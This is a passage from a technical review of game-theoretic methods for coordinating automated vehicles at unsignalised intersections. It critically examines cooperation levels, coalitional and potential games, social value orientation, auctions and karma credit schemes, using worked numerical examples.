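The preprint's formula gives a turning vehicle more weight than one going straight on at every distance between 17.6 and 57.7 m. The turning vehicle's weight becomes infinite at about 17.6 m, where the denominator reaches zero, and is negative at shorter distances. The approaches in the simulation are 40 m long, so turning vehicles would pass through this point on nearly every trip. A program that used this formula would score best by holding a turning vehicle just short of that point. The rearranged formula has neither problem at these distances.

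The preprint's pseudocode contains another inconsistency. It adds up the distances themselves and picks the largest total, which would favour the assignment that keeps vehicles furthest from their destinations. The simulations are unlikely to have gone as well as they did if the program had worked this way, so these are probably mistakes in the write-up. But anyone reproducing the method has to guess which formula Fang and colleagues used.

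Even when converted correctly, the Shanghai data show which vehicle human drivers let through, not which order causes less delay. Drivers' choices partly reflect the law, which favours vehicles going straight on. Among CAVs alone, giving turning vehicles less weight could make the total result worse. The case for doing so is stronger in mixed traffic, because human drivers expect vehicles going straight on to go first and may act on that expectation. The estimate also comes from one intersection and a small number of close encounters, so the figure of 12 m may not hold elsewhere.

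### Whether it is a cooperative game

In a cooperative game, players form coalitions and pursue a joint goal. Fang and colleagues list three requirements:

- **Superadditivity.** Two vehicles together achieve at least as much as the sum of what they achieve separately.
- **Individual rationality.** Each vehicle does better in the coalition than it did before.
- **Group rationality.** The goal of the system is the sum of the individual rewards.

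The score is defined as a sum, so it meets the last requirement. Fang and colleagues do not prove that it meets the others, and whether superadditivity holds depends on what "separately" means. If it means that each vehicle has the road to itself, A and B each lose nothing in the go-or-yield game, but together they lose at least 3 because one has to wait. Cooperation then makes the total worse, so superadditivity fails. If it means that both are present and each pursues its own interest, their total loss is at least 3, and a joint plan achieves that minimum, so superadditivity holds.

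Individual rationality is harder to satisfy. In the five-vehicle example, B crosses without delay under order of arrival but waits 8 s under the order with the lowest total delay.

None of this affects the calculation, because the program compares totals and no vehicle can refuse its assigned level. But it matters for the claim that vehicles cooperate because they all benefit, since a vehicle that could choose whether to take part might have good reason to stay out.

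### Tests with automated vehicles only

Fang and colleagues simulated a single four-way intersection with one or two streams on each approach and nearly ten conflicts between streams. Each run lasted two minutes. In the first case, all vehicles were CAVs, and they compared average travel speed under first-come-first-served, batching, the NCL game, and the NCL game without the correction for turning vehicles.

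Both versions of the game gave higher speeds than either batching or first come, first served at every traffic volume. First come, first served was faster than batching below 200 vehicles per hour per lane, but its speed fell sharply as volume rose. The two versions of the game differed less in heavier traffic because, according to Fang and colleagues, the number of vehicles in each stream then matters more than whether they are turning.

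In one example with eight vehicles, batching let the earliest arrival go first, so every conflicting stream had to wait for a vehicle that was alone in its stream. The NCL game gave one approach the highest priority and another the second highest, which cut total delay almost in half. The improvement comes from accounting for how many vehicles each choice would hold up. A much simpler rule, such as letting the longest queue go first, might achieve part of this gain, but Fang and colleagues did not test one.

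The baseline is also weak. It is the stricter of the two rules called first come, first served, and Pei and colleagues' exact method also beat it by a wide margin in heavy traffic. Comparison with an exact method would have been more informative, because it would have shown how close the chosen assignments come to the optimum.

Two minutes is short for such a test. At 300 vehicles per hour, about ten vehicles enter each lane in that time, and if they arrive at random, the number will often be as low as seven or as high as thirteen. Fang and colleagues do not report averages over repeated runs. The simulation also could not show a wait longer than two minutes, even if the program kept holding a vehicle back.

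### Tests with different shares of automated vehicles

In the second case, the traffic volume was 300 vehicles per hour per lane, and CAVs made up 20%, 60% or 100% of the traffic. All human drivers behaved in the same average way. Speed rose and total delay fell as the share of CAVs increased, with both the NCL game and batching. The NCL game was better at every share, but Fang and colleagues standardise the results, so the differences in seconds are unknown.

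The lowest average speed under the NCL game was higher than the highest under batching. Traffic with four fifths human drivers therefore moved faster under the NCL game than fully automated traffic did under batching. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence for their method, but it could equally mean that their version of batching delays traffic badly. A run at the same volume with only human drivers would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

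To assess safety, the researchers sorted encounters into four classes by PET, the time between one vehicle leaving a conflict area and another entering it. A PET below 0.7 s is a serious conflict, from 0.7 to 1.31 s a general conflict, from 1.31 to 2.25 s a slight conflict, and anything longer a potential conflict. With 100% CAVs, all encounters were slight or potential conflicts, so no PET was below 1.31 s. With fewer CAVs, the shares of serious and general conflicts rose and the shortest PET fell. The average and longest PET also rose, because some human drivers left very short gaps and others left very long ones.

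These results suggest that CAVs using this method keep reasonable distances from one another. But the class boundaries come from a study of merging areas and may not suit crossing paths, where collisions are often more severe. A PET of 1.31 s would also be shorter than the 2 s safety gap in the example with A and B.

### Tests with different kinds of drivers

For the third case, Fang and colleagues sorted the Shanghai drivers into three groups by their speed and acceleration. They then estimated each group's priorities with inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the reward weights that best explain observed behaviour.

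| Group | Share of drivers | Average speed (m/s) | Highest speed (m/s) | Weight on progress | Weight on comfort | Weight on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 13% | 6.29 | 6.98 | 8.33 | 1.56 | 3.69 |
| Normal | 41% | 3.31 | 4.42 | 8.20 | 1.72 | 5.70 |
| Conservative | 46% | 1.34 | 1.60 | 7.79 | 2.10 | 8.44 |

The weights look plausible, since faster drivers put less weight on safety. But speed near an intersection also depends on who had to wait. In most close encounters one driver slows down for the other, so the slow group (46% of the drivers) may be mostly drivers who were giving way at the time. The preprint's reward formula also has the wrong sign for safety, presumably another slip in the write-up. It adds the inverse of time to collision (TTC), so the reward grows as a collision gets closer.

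In the simulation, each human driver enters at their group's average speed and aims for the group's highest speed. A conservative driver therefore never tries to exceed 1.6 m/s, about walking pace, even on an empty road. Fang and colleagues started with 60% CAVs and 40% normal drivers, then replaced half of the normal drivers with conservative ones. The share of vehicles travelling below 2.4 m/s rose from 22% to 67%, a result strongly affected by the conservative drivers' low target speed.

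The new drivers made up 20% of the traffic and were certain to fall below that limit, so they account for up to 20 of the 45 percentage points. At least 25 points must come from other vehicles, many of them probably stuck behind a slow one. Aggressive drivers also increased the share of slow vehicles, despite their own higher speed. Total delay hardly differed between the three mixtures, which is hard to reconcile with so many more slow vehicles unless delay is measured relative to each driver's own target speed. There were no collisions or deadlocks.

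Finally, the researchers simulated the mixture of drivers in the table and then replaced the normal drivers with CAVs that had the same speeds and reward weights. Total delay fell by 42.5%. Average speed rose by 0.3 m/s, which is close to a tenth of the mixture's average target speed of about 3.5 m/s. The shortest PET also rose.

This is the most impressive result in the study, but level assignment may explain only part of it. With 41% CAVs and random mixing, only about 17% of vehicle pairs consist of two CAVs, and the rest include a driver who has not accepted any level. The CAVs also used the lattice planner, while the simulated human drivers chose among six simple actions every 0.1 s, so some of the gain could come from better motion planning. Running the same CAVs with the lattice planner under a first come, first served rule would show how much the levels contribute.

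In one example from this case, an aggressive driver slowed down because the CAVs acted as if they would go first. Fang and colleagues present this as a strength of the method, since the CAVs influence the driver without an agreed protocol. It works in the simulation because each simulated driver looks for the best response to what the others are doing. A real driver might not notice the CAV, or might expect it to back down, which raises a safety question.

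### Later work

No independent replication appears to have been published. Some of the same researchers later reused the models of the three driver groups in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), but replaced level assignment with a potential game. Their tests were more thorough, with 100 trials at each penetration rate. One of the baselines is a cooperative game, but it comes from a study of merging traffic, so the comparison does not show how the 2023 method would have performed.

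The use of ranks has also changed. In *Cooperative Decision-Making for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), CAVs learn to drive by trial and error, and a separate safety check uses a hierarchy among the vehicles. In *Recognize then Resolve*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that the final passing order has to fit the human drivers' intentions, because nobody can control those drivers. Their program therefore first infers what each driver intends and steps in only when the interaction is about to break down. The 2023 method instead chooses the best order for the whole intersection and relies on human drivers to adapt to it.

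## Setting weights from temperament, social preference, bids and credits

In Fang and colleagues' 2023 method, a program ranks the streams without input from passengers. In the methods below, the cooperation level is a continuous weight that comes from the vehicle or its passenger. A weight can express more than a rank, such as a passenger's willingness to wait 3 s for a full bus but not for a single car. It can also reflect how urgent a trip is, though passengers then have a reason to exaggerate the urgency.

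### Coalitions and partial membership

In *Decision Making for Connected Automated Vehicles at Urban Intersections*, Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022) derive the weight from driving style. They start from coalitional games, in which a coalition is a set of players who choose their actions jointly to reduce their total cost. The grand coalition contains every vehicle at the intersection, so its best joint choice is the system optimum for the chosen costs. In a single-player coalition, a vehicle reduces only its own cost.

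In a fuzzy coalitional game, a vehicle can belong partly to a coalition, whereas an ordinary coalitional game allows only full membership or none. Here each vehicle puts a share *p* of itself into the grand coalition and keeps 1 − *p* for itself.

The share depends on the vehicle's aggressiveness *κ*, which runs from −1 (timid) to 1 (aggressive):

*p* = exp(−π*κ*²).

Aggressiveness also affects the vehicle's own cost, which combines safety and efficiency. The safety part rises when the vehicle closes in on the car ahead or would reach a conflict point at nearly the same time as another car. The efficiency part is the square of its time gap to the car ahead. Efficiency has a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−2*κ*)), and safety has the remaining weight.

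| Aggressiveness *κ* | Weight on safety | Weight on efficiency | Share in the grand coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

The group's cost is the sum of the vehicles' costs, each multiplied by the vehicle's share. An aggressive car that gives little weight to other vehicles' costs therefore has little influence on the group's decision, which seems reasonable. But a timid car at −0.8 has the same small share, so its preference for a wide gap also has little influence. The bell-shaped curve is an assumption, and Hang and colleagues give no evidence that timid drivers care less about others.

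The program minimises the group's cost at an upper level and each vehicle's own cost at a lower level. This separation matters. If the program simply added up all the costs, each vehicle's cost would count *p* times inside the group and 1 − *p* times outside it. The shares would cancel, and the result would be the grand coalition. (A fuzzy version of the Shapley value, a participant's average marginal contribution, then divides the group's benefit among the vehicles.)

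### Three test cases

All three cases simulate CAVs only, each from fixed starting positions. The first case varies the aggressiveness of three cars, and car 1 turns left. Speeds are root mean squares, which are slightly higher than ordinary averages.

| Aggressiveness of cars 1, 2 and 3 | Speed of car 1 (m/s) | Speed of all cars (m/s) | Shortest time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 | 4.97 | 4.42 | 2.07 |
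| −0.8, 0, 0 | 4.96 | 4.89 | 2.07 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 5.71 | 5.28 | 2.01 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 6.26 | 5.46 | 1.60 |
| 1, 0.8, 0 | 6.13 | 5.68 | 1.54 |
| 1, 0.8, 1 | 6.71 | 6.37 | 1.72 |

A car benefits from a high setting. When car 1 raises its setting from 0 to 1 and the others stay at 0, it gains 0.55 m/s. Car 2 loses no speed and car 3 loses only 0.09 m/s, but the shortest time to collision falls from 2.01 to 1.60 s, close to the program's limit of 1.5 s. Car 1 therefore gains speed mainly by using up the safety margin. The scheme does not stop a passenger from choosing the highest setting on every trip.

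Hang and colleagues consider it a strength that aggressive cars do not slow traffic. However, a more aggressive setting also shifts each car's own weights from safety to efficiency, so faster traffic is to be expected.

Only the second case compares all three kinds of game. In it, four cars meet, and car 1 has an aggressiveness of 0.8 while the others have values between −0.2 and 0.

| Game | Car 1 (m/s) | Car 2 (m/s) | Car 3 (m/s) | Car 4 (m/s) | All cars (m/s) | Shortest time to collision (s) |
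|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 6.29 | 3.09 | 4.01 | 5.31 | 4.83 | 1.52 |
| Fuzzy coalition | 6.14 | 3.35 | 4.29 | 5.35 | 4.96 | 1.70 |
| Grand coalition | 6.07 | 4.02 | 4.85 | 5.74 | 5.23 | 2.01 |

The fuzzy game is a rather poor compromise between individual and social benefit in this case, although Hang and colleagues describe it as a good one. Compared with the non-cooperative game, it achieves only a third of the grand coalition's gain in overall speed, yet car 1 loses two thirds of what it would lose in the grand coalition. Three of the four cars have shares of at least 0.88 in the group, so one car that stays mostly outside may be enough to lose much of the benefit.

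The third case has eight cars and ten conflicts, and compares the fuzzy game with an earlier method in which vehicles resolve conflicts among themselves. Overall speed rose from 4.60 to 5.77 m/s, and every car was faster. The shortest time to collision improved for six of the ten conflicting pairs and worsened for four. Computing time per step fell from 0.118 to 0.052 s. The comparison leaves out the grand coalition, so it doesn't show how much performance is lost through partial membership.

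### Social value orientation

Social value orientation (SVO) is a measure from social psychology of how much people care about others' rewards compared with their own. It expresses this as an angle *θ*, and a vehicle chooses the action with the highest utility

*u* = cos *θ* × own reward + sin *θ* × others' reward.

At an angle of 0°, the vehicle is egoistic and gives weight only to its own reward. At 45°, it is prosocial and gives its own reward and the other's the same weight. Negative angles describe competitive people, who want to do better than others.

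Suppose vehicle A can either go first, which delays vehicle B by 4 s, or yield, which delays A by 3 s. Each vehicle's reward is its delay with a minus sign.

| Angle of A | Utility of going | Utility of yielding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | −3.00 | Go |
| 30° | −2.00 | −2.60 | Go |
| 45° | −2.83 | −2.12 | Yield |
| 90° | −4.00 | 0 | Yield |

A changes its choice where tan *θ* = 3/4, at about 37°. If B were the full bus from the go-or-yield game, whose wait counts as 30 against A's 3, an angle of 6° would be enough to change A's choice. At 45°, A always picks the option that minimises their total delay, though this ignores anyone queuing behind. Larger angles can cause deadlock, because two vehicles at 90° would each wait for the other. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) likewise puts the best angle for CAVs in mixed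 traffic between pure egoism and pure altruism.

In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) estimate another driver's angle from how the car moves. Their program first learns from recorded traffic what drivers value. It then predicts the driver's path at different angles and looks for the angle whose prediction best matches the observed path.

The predictions were tested on 92 merges recorded on a US highway. The baseline predicted each car's path without any interaction between drivers. Modelling the interaction but treating every driver as egoistic reduced the squared error in position by 5%. Using the best fixed angle for each encounter reduced it by 18%, and letting the angle change during the encounter reduced it by 25%.

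The changing angle makes it doubtful that SVO measures a stable temperament. In one merge, a driver appeared egoistic while leaving no gap, prosocial when dropping back, and egoistic again once the other car was in. Merging drivers were also more competitive than drivers already in the lane, which suggests that the angle partly reflects the driver's situation.

There is less evidence for intersections. Schwarting and colleagues simulated an autonomous vehicle making a left turn. Two egoistic cars drove on, but a third, altruistic one slowed down, so the autonomous vehicle turned in front of it. Tong, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation*, built the measure into a program that learns to drive by trial and error, and tested it in scenarios taken from real traffic.

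### Swapping places in a queue

*Sharing is Caring* (Buckman, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) uses the angle to improve on first come, first served. A coordinator starts with the order of arrival and compares each vehicle with the next one in the queue. It calculates both vehicles' waits in both orders, and swaps them if that raises the utility of each.

Suppose a swap would delay the front vehicle by 2 s and save the next one 3 s. The front vehicle agrees if tan *θ* is greater than 2/3, which means *θ* is above 34°, so it would refuse at 30° and agree at 45°. In the simulated intersection, the swaps determine the order in which vehicles enter, and traffic lights signal when each one can go.

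Buckman and colleagues ran 25 simulations with 12 vehicles each.

| Rule and angles | Average wait (s) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order of arrival | 5.25 | – |
| Swaps, all at 0° | 4.94 | 6% |
| Swaps, mixture of 0°, 30° and 45° | 4.43 | 16% |
| Swaps, all at 45° | 4.07 | 22% |

According to Buckman and colleagues, egoistic vehicles benefit because some swaps cost the front vehicle nothing, for instance when another car is blocking its path anyway. (The published rule requires both utilities to rise, which would exclude these swaps, so the program presumably accepts ties.)

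In the mixture, egoistic vehicles gained more than prosocial ones because of how the rule treats a vehicle at 0°. In front, it refuses every swap that would delay it, and behind, it accepts every swap that helps it. Declaring 0° is therefore the best way for a vehicle to keep its own wait short in any single swap. If every vehicle does so, the average saving falls from 1.18 s under full cooperation to 0.31 s.

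Buckman and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the coordinator can observe human drivers' angles and that designers set the angles of CAVs. But a manufacturer may not want to sell a car that waits longer than its competitors' cars. Estimating the angle from motion, as Schwarting and colleagues do, would prevent false declarations, but drivers could still gain priority by pushing in if CAVs wait whenever a driver seems egoistic.

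Human drivers also fare worse under the scheme. They do not tell the coordinator which way they will turn, so it has to reserve all three directions for them. When every vehicle was at 45°, the swaps tended to favour CAVs and made some human drivers wait longer.

### Why urgency needs a price

If road users can claim to be in a hurry without giving anything up, they will all claim to be in the greatest possible hurry, and the coordinator might as well draw lots. This reflects a more general limit. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem that Hylland proved in 1980 about one-off decisions with at least three possible outcomes and no payments. If a rule for such decisions always makes honesty the best strategy and never misses a chance to help someone without harming anyone else, it must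 amount to picking a person at random and choosing that person's favourite outcome.

There are two obvious ways to make a claim costly. The vehicle can pay money now, or it can give up priority later.

### Auctions

*Auction-based autonomous intersection management* (Carlino, Boyles and Stone, 2013) gives each driver a software "wallet" that bids automatically. Each time the intersection can admit another vehicle, the vehicles at the front of each lane compete in an auction. Drivers further back can add to the bid for their lane's front vehicle, because they also benefit when it moves. The lane with the highest total wins and pays the second-highest total, which its bidders split in proportion to their bids.

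In their example, driver B bids 30 cents and G, who is behind B, adds 20, for a total of 50. The next-highest bid, from another lane, is 40. B wins and pays 60% of 40 cents, or 24 cents, while G pays 16. G then has to bid again and could lose repeatedly to newcomers in other lanes.

A second-price auction normally encourages honest bids because a single bidder who wins pays the rival's bid, so changing their own bid affects only whether they win. Sharing the bill weakens this incentive. If B bids 21 cents instead of 30, the lane still wins with 41 cents, but B pays only 20.5 cents instead of 24. B could therefore gain by bidding less than going first is worth to it, and G might gain even more by bidding nothing if B can win alone.

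The wallet for general use bids its remaining budget divided by the number of intersections left on the route. With 500 cents, it bids 50 cents when ten intersections remain and 100 cents when five remain.

To protect drivers with little money and keep traffic moving, the system also multiplies the bids of vehicles that have waited a long time, have room on the road ahead or can cross together with vehicles already admitted. It raises a zero bid to 1 cent, for example, and multiplies it by the number of seconds the driver has been standing still. If no other multiplier applied, a driver who bid nothing against a steady stream of moving cars would get through after just over 50 s if those cars bid 50 cents each, and after more than eight minutes if they bid 500 cents.

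Carlino and colleagues simulated 30,000 drivers in each of four cities, with a mix of stop signs, traffic signals and reservations. The table shows average trip times in seconds.

| City | Order of arrival | Equal bids | Auction | Equal bids with system multipliers | Auction with system multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 4,846 | 4,805 | 4,647 | 4,696 | 4,337 |
| Baton Rouge | 1,599 | 1,752 | 1,821 | 1,240 | 1,236 |
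| San Francisco | 1,883 | 1,878 | 1,596 | 1,593 | 1,573 |
| Seattle | 4,713 | 2,926 | 2,666 | 3,599 | 3,488 |

The auction with multipliers was faster than order of arrival in every city, and most of the improvement remained when all drivers bid the same amount. Replacing equal bids with bids based on what each driver was willing to pay reduced trip times by 8% in Austin, 3% in Seattle and about 1% or less in the other two cities. Without multipliers, the auction was worse than order of arrival in Baton Rouge. The results are averages of only three runs per city, and in some versions the Austin runs differed by more than 100 s. They agree with Levin and Boyles' finding that auctions help mainly by giving longer queues more capacity.

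An auction is mainly meant to let people in a hurry go first, and it can do so even if average delay does not improve. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2024) describes an auction for reservations in which delay fell noticeably for drivers who bid between 100 and 150 cents, and hardly fell further above 1,000. Average delay was about the same as under first come, first served in light traffic, but higher in heavier traffic. Drivers who bid little therefore waited longer so that higher bidders could go sooner.

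Honest bidding is harder to guarantee when vehicles keep arriving. In *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020), the driver at the front of each lane declares a value of time. A price based only on the vehicles already there can be wrong because a higher bidder may arrive later and change how long each vehicle waits. Drivers may then gain by declaring a false value. *GAMEOPT+* (2024) claims that honest bids remain the best strategy even with several vehicles per lane. But its proof adds the groups of conflicting vehicles one at a time and treats each addition as a static auction, which seems to leave out the effect of later arrivals.

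Other schemes let vehicles deal with each other more directly. *Pay for intersection priority* (2020) proposes a market in which connected vehicles pay for priority through digital wallets. In *A Framework for Self-Enforced Interaction Between Connected Vehicles* (2020), each vehicle weighs energy use against a value of time set by its user, and differences between users make deals possible. Its simulations suggest up to a threefold improvement in time and energy efficiency over first come, first served, which is a weak baseline. Letting users set their own value of time also raises again the question of whether they will state it honestly.

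Recent auction designs use traffic lights again. In *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* (2025), vehicles bid for a green light, and their bids rise the longer they wait. This helps people with a low value of time, but the model assumes that the system knows each user's value of time. Roocroft and Rinaldi (2025) combine a second-price auction with priorities for different modes of transport, so public policy and willingness to pay both affect who gets the green light.

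### Credits earned by yielding

Karma schemes replace money with credits. Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, study two vehicles that meet at an intersection:

1. Each vehicle has between 0 and 12 credits and bids any number it can afford.
2. The higher bidder goes first. A coin toss decides ties.
3. The winner pays its bid to the vehicle that waited, as far as the limit of 12 allows.

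Suppose vehicle A has 7 credits and is in a hurry, while vehicle B has 5 and is not. A bids 3 and B bids 0, so A crosses first and its 3 credits go to B. A now has 4 credits, and B has 8 to use when it is in a hurry.

A vehicle with time to spare gains nothing by overstating its urgency, because it loses nothing by waiting and may earn credits. When it is in a hurry, it has to choose how many credits to bid and how many to save. Censi and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium of the bidding instead of prescribing this choice.

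In their simulations, 200 vehicles met at random over 1,000 periods. At each meeting, a vehicle had a 50% chance of being in a hurry, in which case waiting had a cost of 3. If priority were decided by a coin toss, the average cost per meeting would be 1.5. If a central planner knew which vehicles were in a hurry and always gave them priority, the average would be 0.75, because there would be a cost only when both vehicles were in a hurry.

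The results depended on how much weight vehicles gave to future costs. Vehicles that considered only present costs bid all their karma whenever they were in a hurry, and the outcome was poor, though still better than a coin toss. When vehicles counted a cost at the next meeting as 85% of the same cost now, the result came very close to the central planner's in both efficiency and fairness. Censi and colleagues measured fairness by the spread of accumulated costs. At most weights above 40%, karma was fairer than that planner, which ignores who has waited before. A planner that also broke ties in favour of vehicles with higher past costs did best on both measures.

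This result is encouraging for a scheme without a central planner, but the model is simple. Every vehicle is equally likely to be in a hurry, every delay is the same length, and only two vehicles meet at a time. The calculation also may not have reached a true equilibrium when vehicles valued the future at 90% or more.

Elokda and colleagues explain with a two-day example why repetition encourages honesty. It concerns priority lanes on a highway with room for half the travellers. Each traveller gets one token, which buys access on one of the two days, and has an equal chance of high urgency *h* or low urgency *l* on each day. Using the token on a day of low urgency is worth *l*. In the worst case for saving it, everyone else saves theirs too, so the traveller has only a 50% chance of access on the second day. Saving is then worth

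½ × (*h* + *l*)/2 = (*h* + *l*)/4,

which is more than *l* if *h* is greater than 3*l*. Honesty on the first day is then the best strategy whatever the others do.

Karma also changes what counts as the system optimum. Elokda and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, its equilibria maximise long-run Nash welfare, the product of all users' improvements over a poor default outcome. If a user exaggerates every urgency tenfold, the product becomes ten times larger under every plan, so the best plan does not change. Users who are rarely in a hurry get priority on the few occasions when they are, ahead of users who are always in a hurry. This may not minimise total delay on any particular day.

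In the experiment reported in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), almost all active participants did at least as well as under a scheme that ignored urgency. Their main mistake was to bid too much when urgency was low, which left them fewer credits for later. Software that bids for passengers could avoid this if the passengers report honestly how urgent their trip is.

Other theoretical results suggest caution. *Credit Fairness* (2026) deals with shared resources in general. It reports that Freeman and colleagues studied two settings and proved that, in one of them, no scheme that allocates resources as demand arises can be both Pareto-efficient and strategy-proof (nobody can gain by misreporting). The paper also describes an earlier credit scheme that guarantees each user a fixed fraction of their own share on demand. At an intersection, a cap on waiting time could similarly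 protect a vehicle that has run out of credits.

### Wealth and fleets

In a money auction, a wealthy passenger on a shopping trip can outbid a poorer one who is late for work. Carlino and colleagues' multipliers reduce this problem, but a high enough bid still wins. Elokda and colleagues point to public resistance to road pricing, reflected in the nickname "Lexus lanes" for toll lanes on US highways. Vickrey developed his idea of congestion pricing in 1952, for the New York subway, but Manhattan did not begin charging drivers until January 2025. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) suggests exempting ambulances from bidding and giving discounts to disabled drivers, low-emission cars or cars with several occupants. The operator would have to check who qualifies, or drivers could misreport their status instead of their urgency.

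A fleet owner has further advantages. If one company owns the vehicles in both the highest-bidding and second-highest-bidding lanes in a second-price auction, it can withhold the second bid and still win, paying only the third-highest total. Under an SVO-based scheme, a company could program its cars to be generous to one another and egoistic towards everyone else.

Karma keeps money out of the bidding itself, but people could still trade credits. In Censi and colleagues' version, the winner's credits go directly to the other vehicle. Two drivers could arrange to meet at a quiet intersection, where one bids five credits and goes first, and the other pays for the credits in cash. A fleet could use the same method to pass credits to whichever of its cars needs them. In Elokda and colleagues' highway example, the credits go into a common pool that the operator redistributes to all users, which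 makes such transfers pointless.

If each vehicle has its own account, owners can get a larger share of the redistributed credits by buying a second car. *CARMA* (2022), which proposes karma for congested roads, notes that wealthy travellers bought additional vehicles when Chinese cities restricted driving by licence plate. Giving accounts to people instead of vehicles would prevent owners from gaining credits this way, but the operator would then need to know who is in each car. Driverless taxis raise another problem because they lose little by waiting when empty. A taxi company that pooled its credits could earn them with empty cars and spend them on cars with passengers, which private owners cannot do.

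*Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) proposes a scheme without bids. It adjusts vehicles' recorded arrival times at an intersection, so that vehicles on some routes cross slightly earlier and those on others slightly later. A planner can use these adjustments to steer drivers away from congested routes. Because the adjustment depends on the route and not on the person travelling, neither wealth nor exaggeration helps a driver, but the scheme also cannot prioritise urgent trips.

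## Potential games and weights from marginal contribution

Passengers who set their own weights may have a reason to misstate them. A program can avoid this by calculating each vehicle's weight from its effect on the whole group. Fang and colleagues do this in the adaptive potential game, their 2026 successor to the 2023 level-assignment method. It combines a potential game, in which a single function tracks what any vehicle gains by changing its own action, with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each vehicle adds to the group's result.

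### One function that tracks every gain

In an exact potential game, when one vehicle changes its action and the others keep theirs, the change in that vehicle's cost equals the change in a shared function called the potential. A planner can then find an equilibrium by minimising this function, without repeatedly working out each vehicle's best response.

*Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, 2022) shows how to design driving costs with this property. Each vehicle's cost includes an individual term, such as delay or discomfort, that depends only on its own actions. It also includes a pairwise term for every other vehicle, such as a penalty for coming too close, which must be the same for both vehicles in the pair. The potential is the sum of all the individual terms plus each pairwise term counted once. When one vehicle changes its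 action, the only terms of the potential that change are those in that vehicle's cost.

The go-or-yield game between vehicles A and B has this form. Each vehicle's own cost is 3 if it yields and 0 if it goes. The pairwise cost is 100 if both go, 2 if both yield, and 0 if only one goes.

| Actions | Sum of own costs | Pairwise cost | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
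| One goes, one yields | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both yield | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

If both are waiting and A decides to go, A's cost falls from 5 to 0, and the potential falls by the same amount, from 8 to 3.

Every change that benefits the vehicle making it lowers the potential. If the number of joint choices is finite, vehicles that take turns improving their own result must therefore eventually stop, and they stop at a Nash equilibrium. If vehicles can choose any acceleration within a range, the improvements could continue forever in ever smaller steps. Liu and colleagues ignore gains below a chosen threshold to prevent this.

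### Equilibrium and system optimum

Fang and colleagues argue that optimising the potential reconciles each vehicle's interest with the system optimum. This holds only if the system optimum is defined as the optimum of the potential. Let *F* be the sum of the vehicles' own costs and *P* the sum of the pairwise costs, with each pair counted once. The potential is *F* + *P*, but the total cost is *F* + 2*P*, because both vehicles in a pair bear the pairwise cost.

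Suppose A crosses first, and B can either follow closely or leave a wide gap. If B follows closely, it receives a penalty of 4 for delay, and each vehicle receives a penalty of 3 for being close to the other. If B leaves a wide gap, the only penalty is 8 for B's delay.

| B's choice | *F* | *P* | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow closely | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Leave a wide gap | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

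Minimising the potential selects the close gap, although the wide gap has the lower total cost. Widening the gap would add 4 to B's delay cost and take only 3 off its other costs. It would also lower A's cost by 3, but B's cost does not include that reduction.

B would widen the gap if it counted A's closeness cost as well as its own, as a prosocial vehicle with a social value orientation of 45° does. If every vehicle did this, the potential would be *F* + 2*P*, and the system optimum would be an equilibrium. Fang and colleagues begin with an objective that weights the system score by *λ* and the sum of the individual scores by 1 − *λ*. This works out as *F* + (2 − *λ*)*P*, which equals *F* + 2*P* when *λ* = 0. They never give a value for *λ*, but the formula they then use corresponds to *λ* = 1, the plain potential.

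There is a limit to how much this choice can cost. If no cost is negative, then for any plan

*F* + *P* ≤ *F* + 2*P* ≤ 2(*F* + *P*).

Call the plan with the lowest potential X and the plan with the lowest total cost Y. Then

total cost of X ≤ 2 × potential of X ≤ 2 × potential of Y ≤ 2 × total cost of Y.

The total cost of X is therefore at most twice the optimum. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this as a special case of a more general result in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*. The ratio of X's total cost to the optimum is 10/8, or 1.25, in the example, and it approaches 2 when nearly all the cost of X is pairwise.

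The bound does not cover other equilibria. Suppose B is the full bus, with a waiting cost of 30, and both vehicles are waiting, so the potential is 3 + 30 + 2 = 35. If B moves first, the potential falls to 3. If A moves first, the potential falls to 30 and stays there, because A would lose by yielding and B would cause a collision by going. This outcome is also an equilibrium, but its cost is ten times the optimum.

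Fang and colleagues overlook this possibility in a proof that treats the end of any series of individual improvements as the global optimum. They also say the global optimum is unique, which would help prevent deadlock. But with two identical vehicles, "A first" and "B first" have the same potential, so the vehicles still need a tie-breaking rule.

*How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues, 2022) models driving as competition for pieces of road at particular times and derives a limit on the cost of the worst equilibrium. If the cost of using a piece of road rises linearly with the number of vehicles there, no equilibrium costs more than 2.5 times the optimum. The limit falls to 1.6 if each vehicle's own costs are also at least as large as its proximity costs. The bus example exceeds both limits because its collision penalty is too steep for the linear condition. With linear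 costs, sharing a space with one other vehicle would at most double a vehicle's cost, but in the example the cost rises from 0 when a vehicle goes alone to 100 in a collision.

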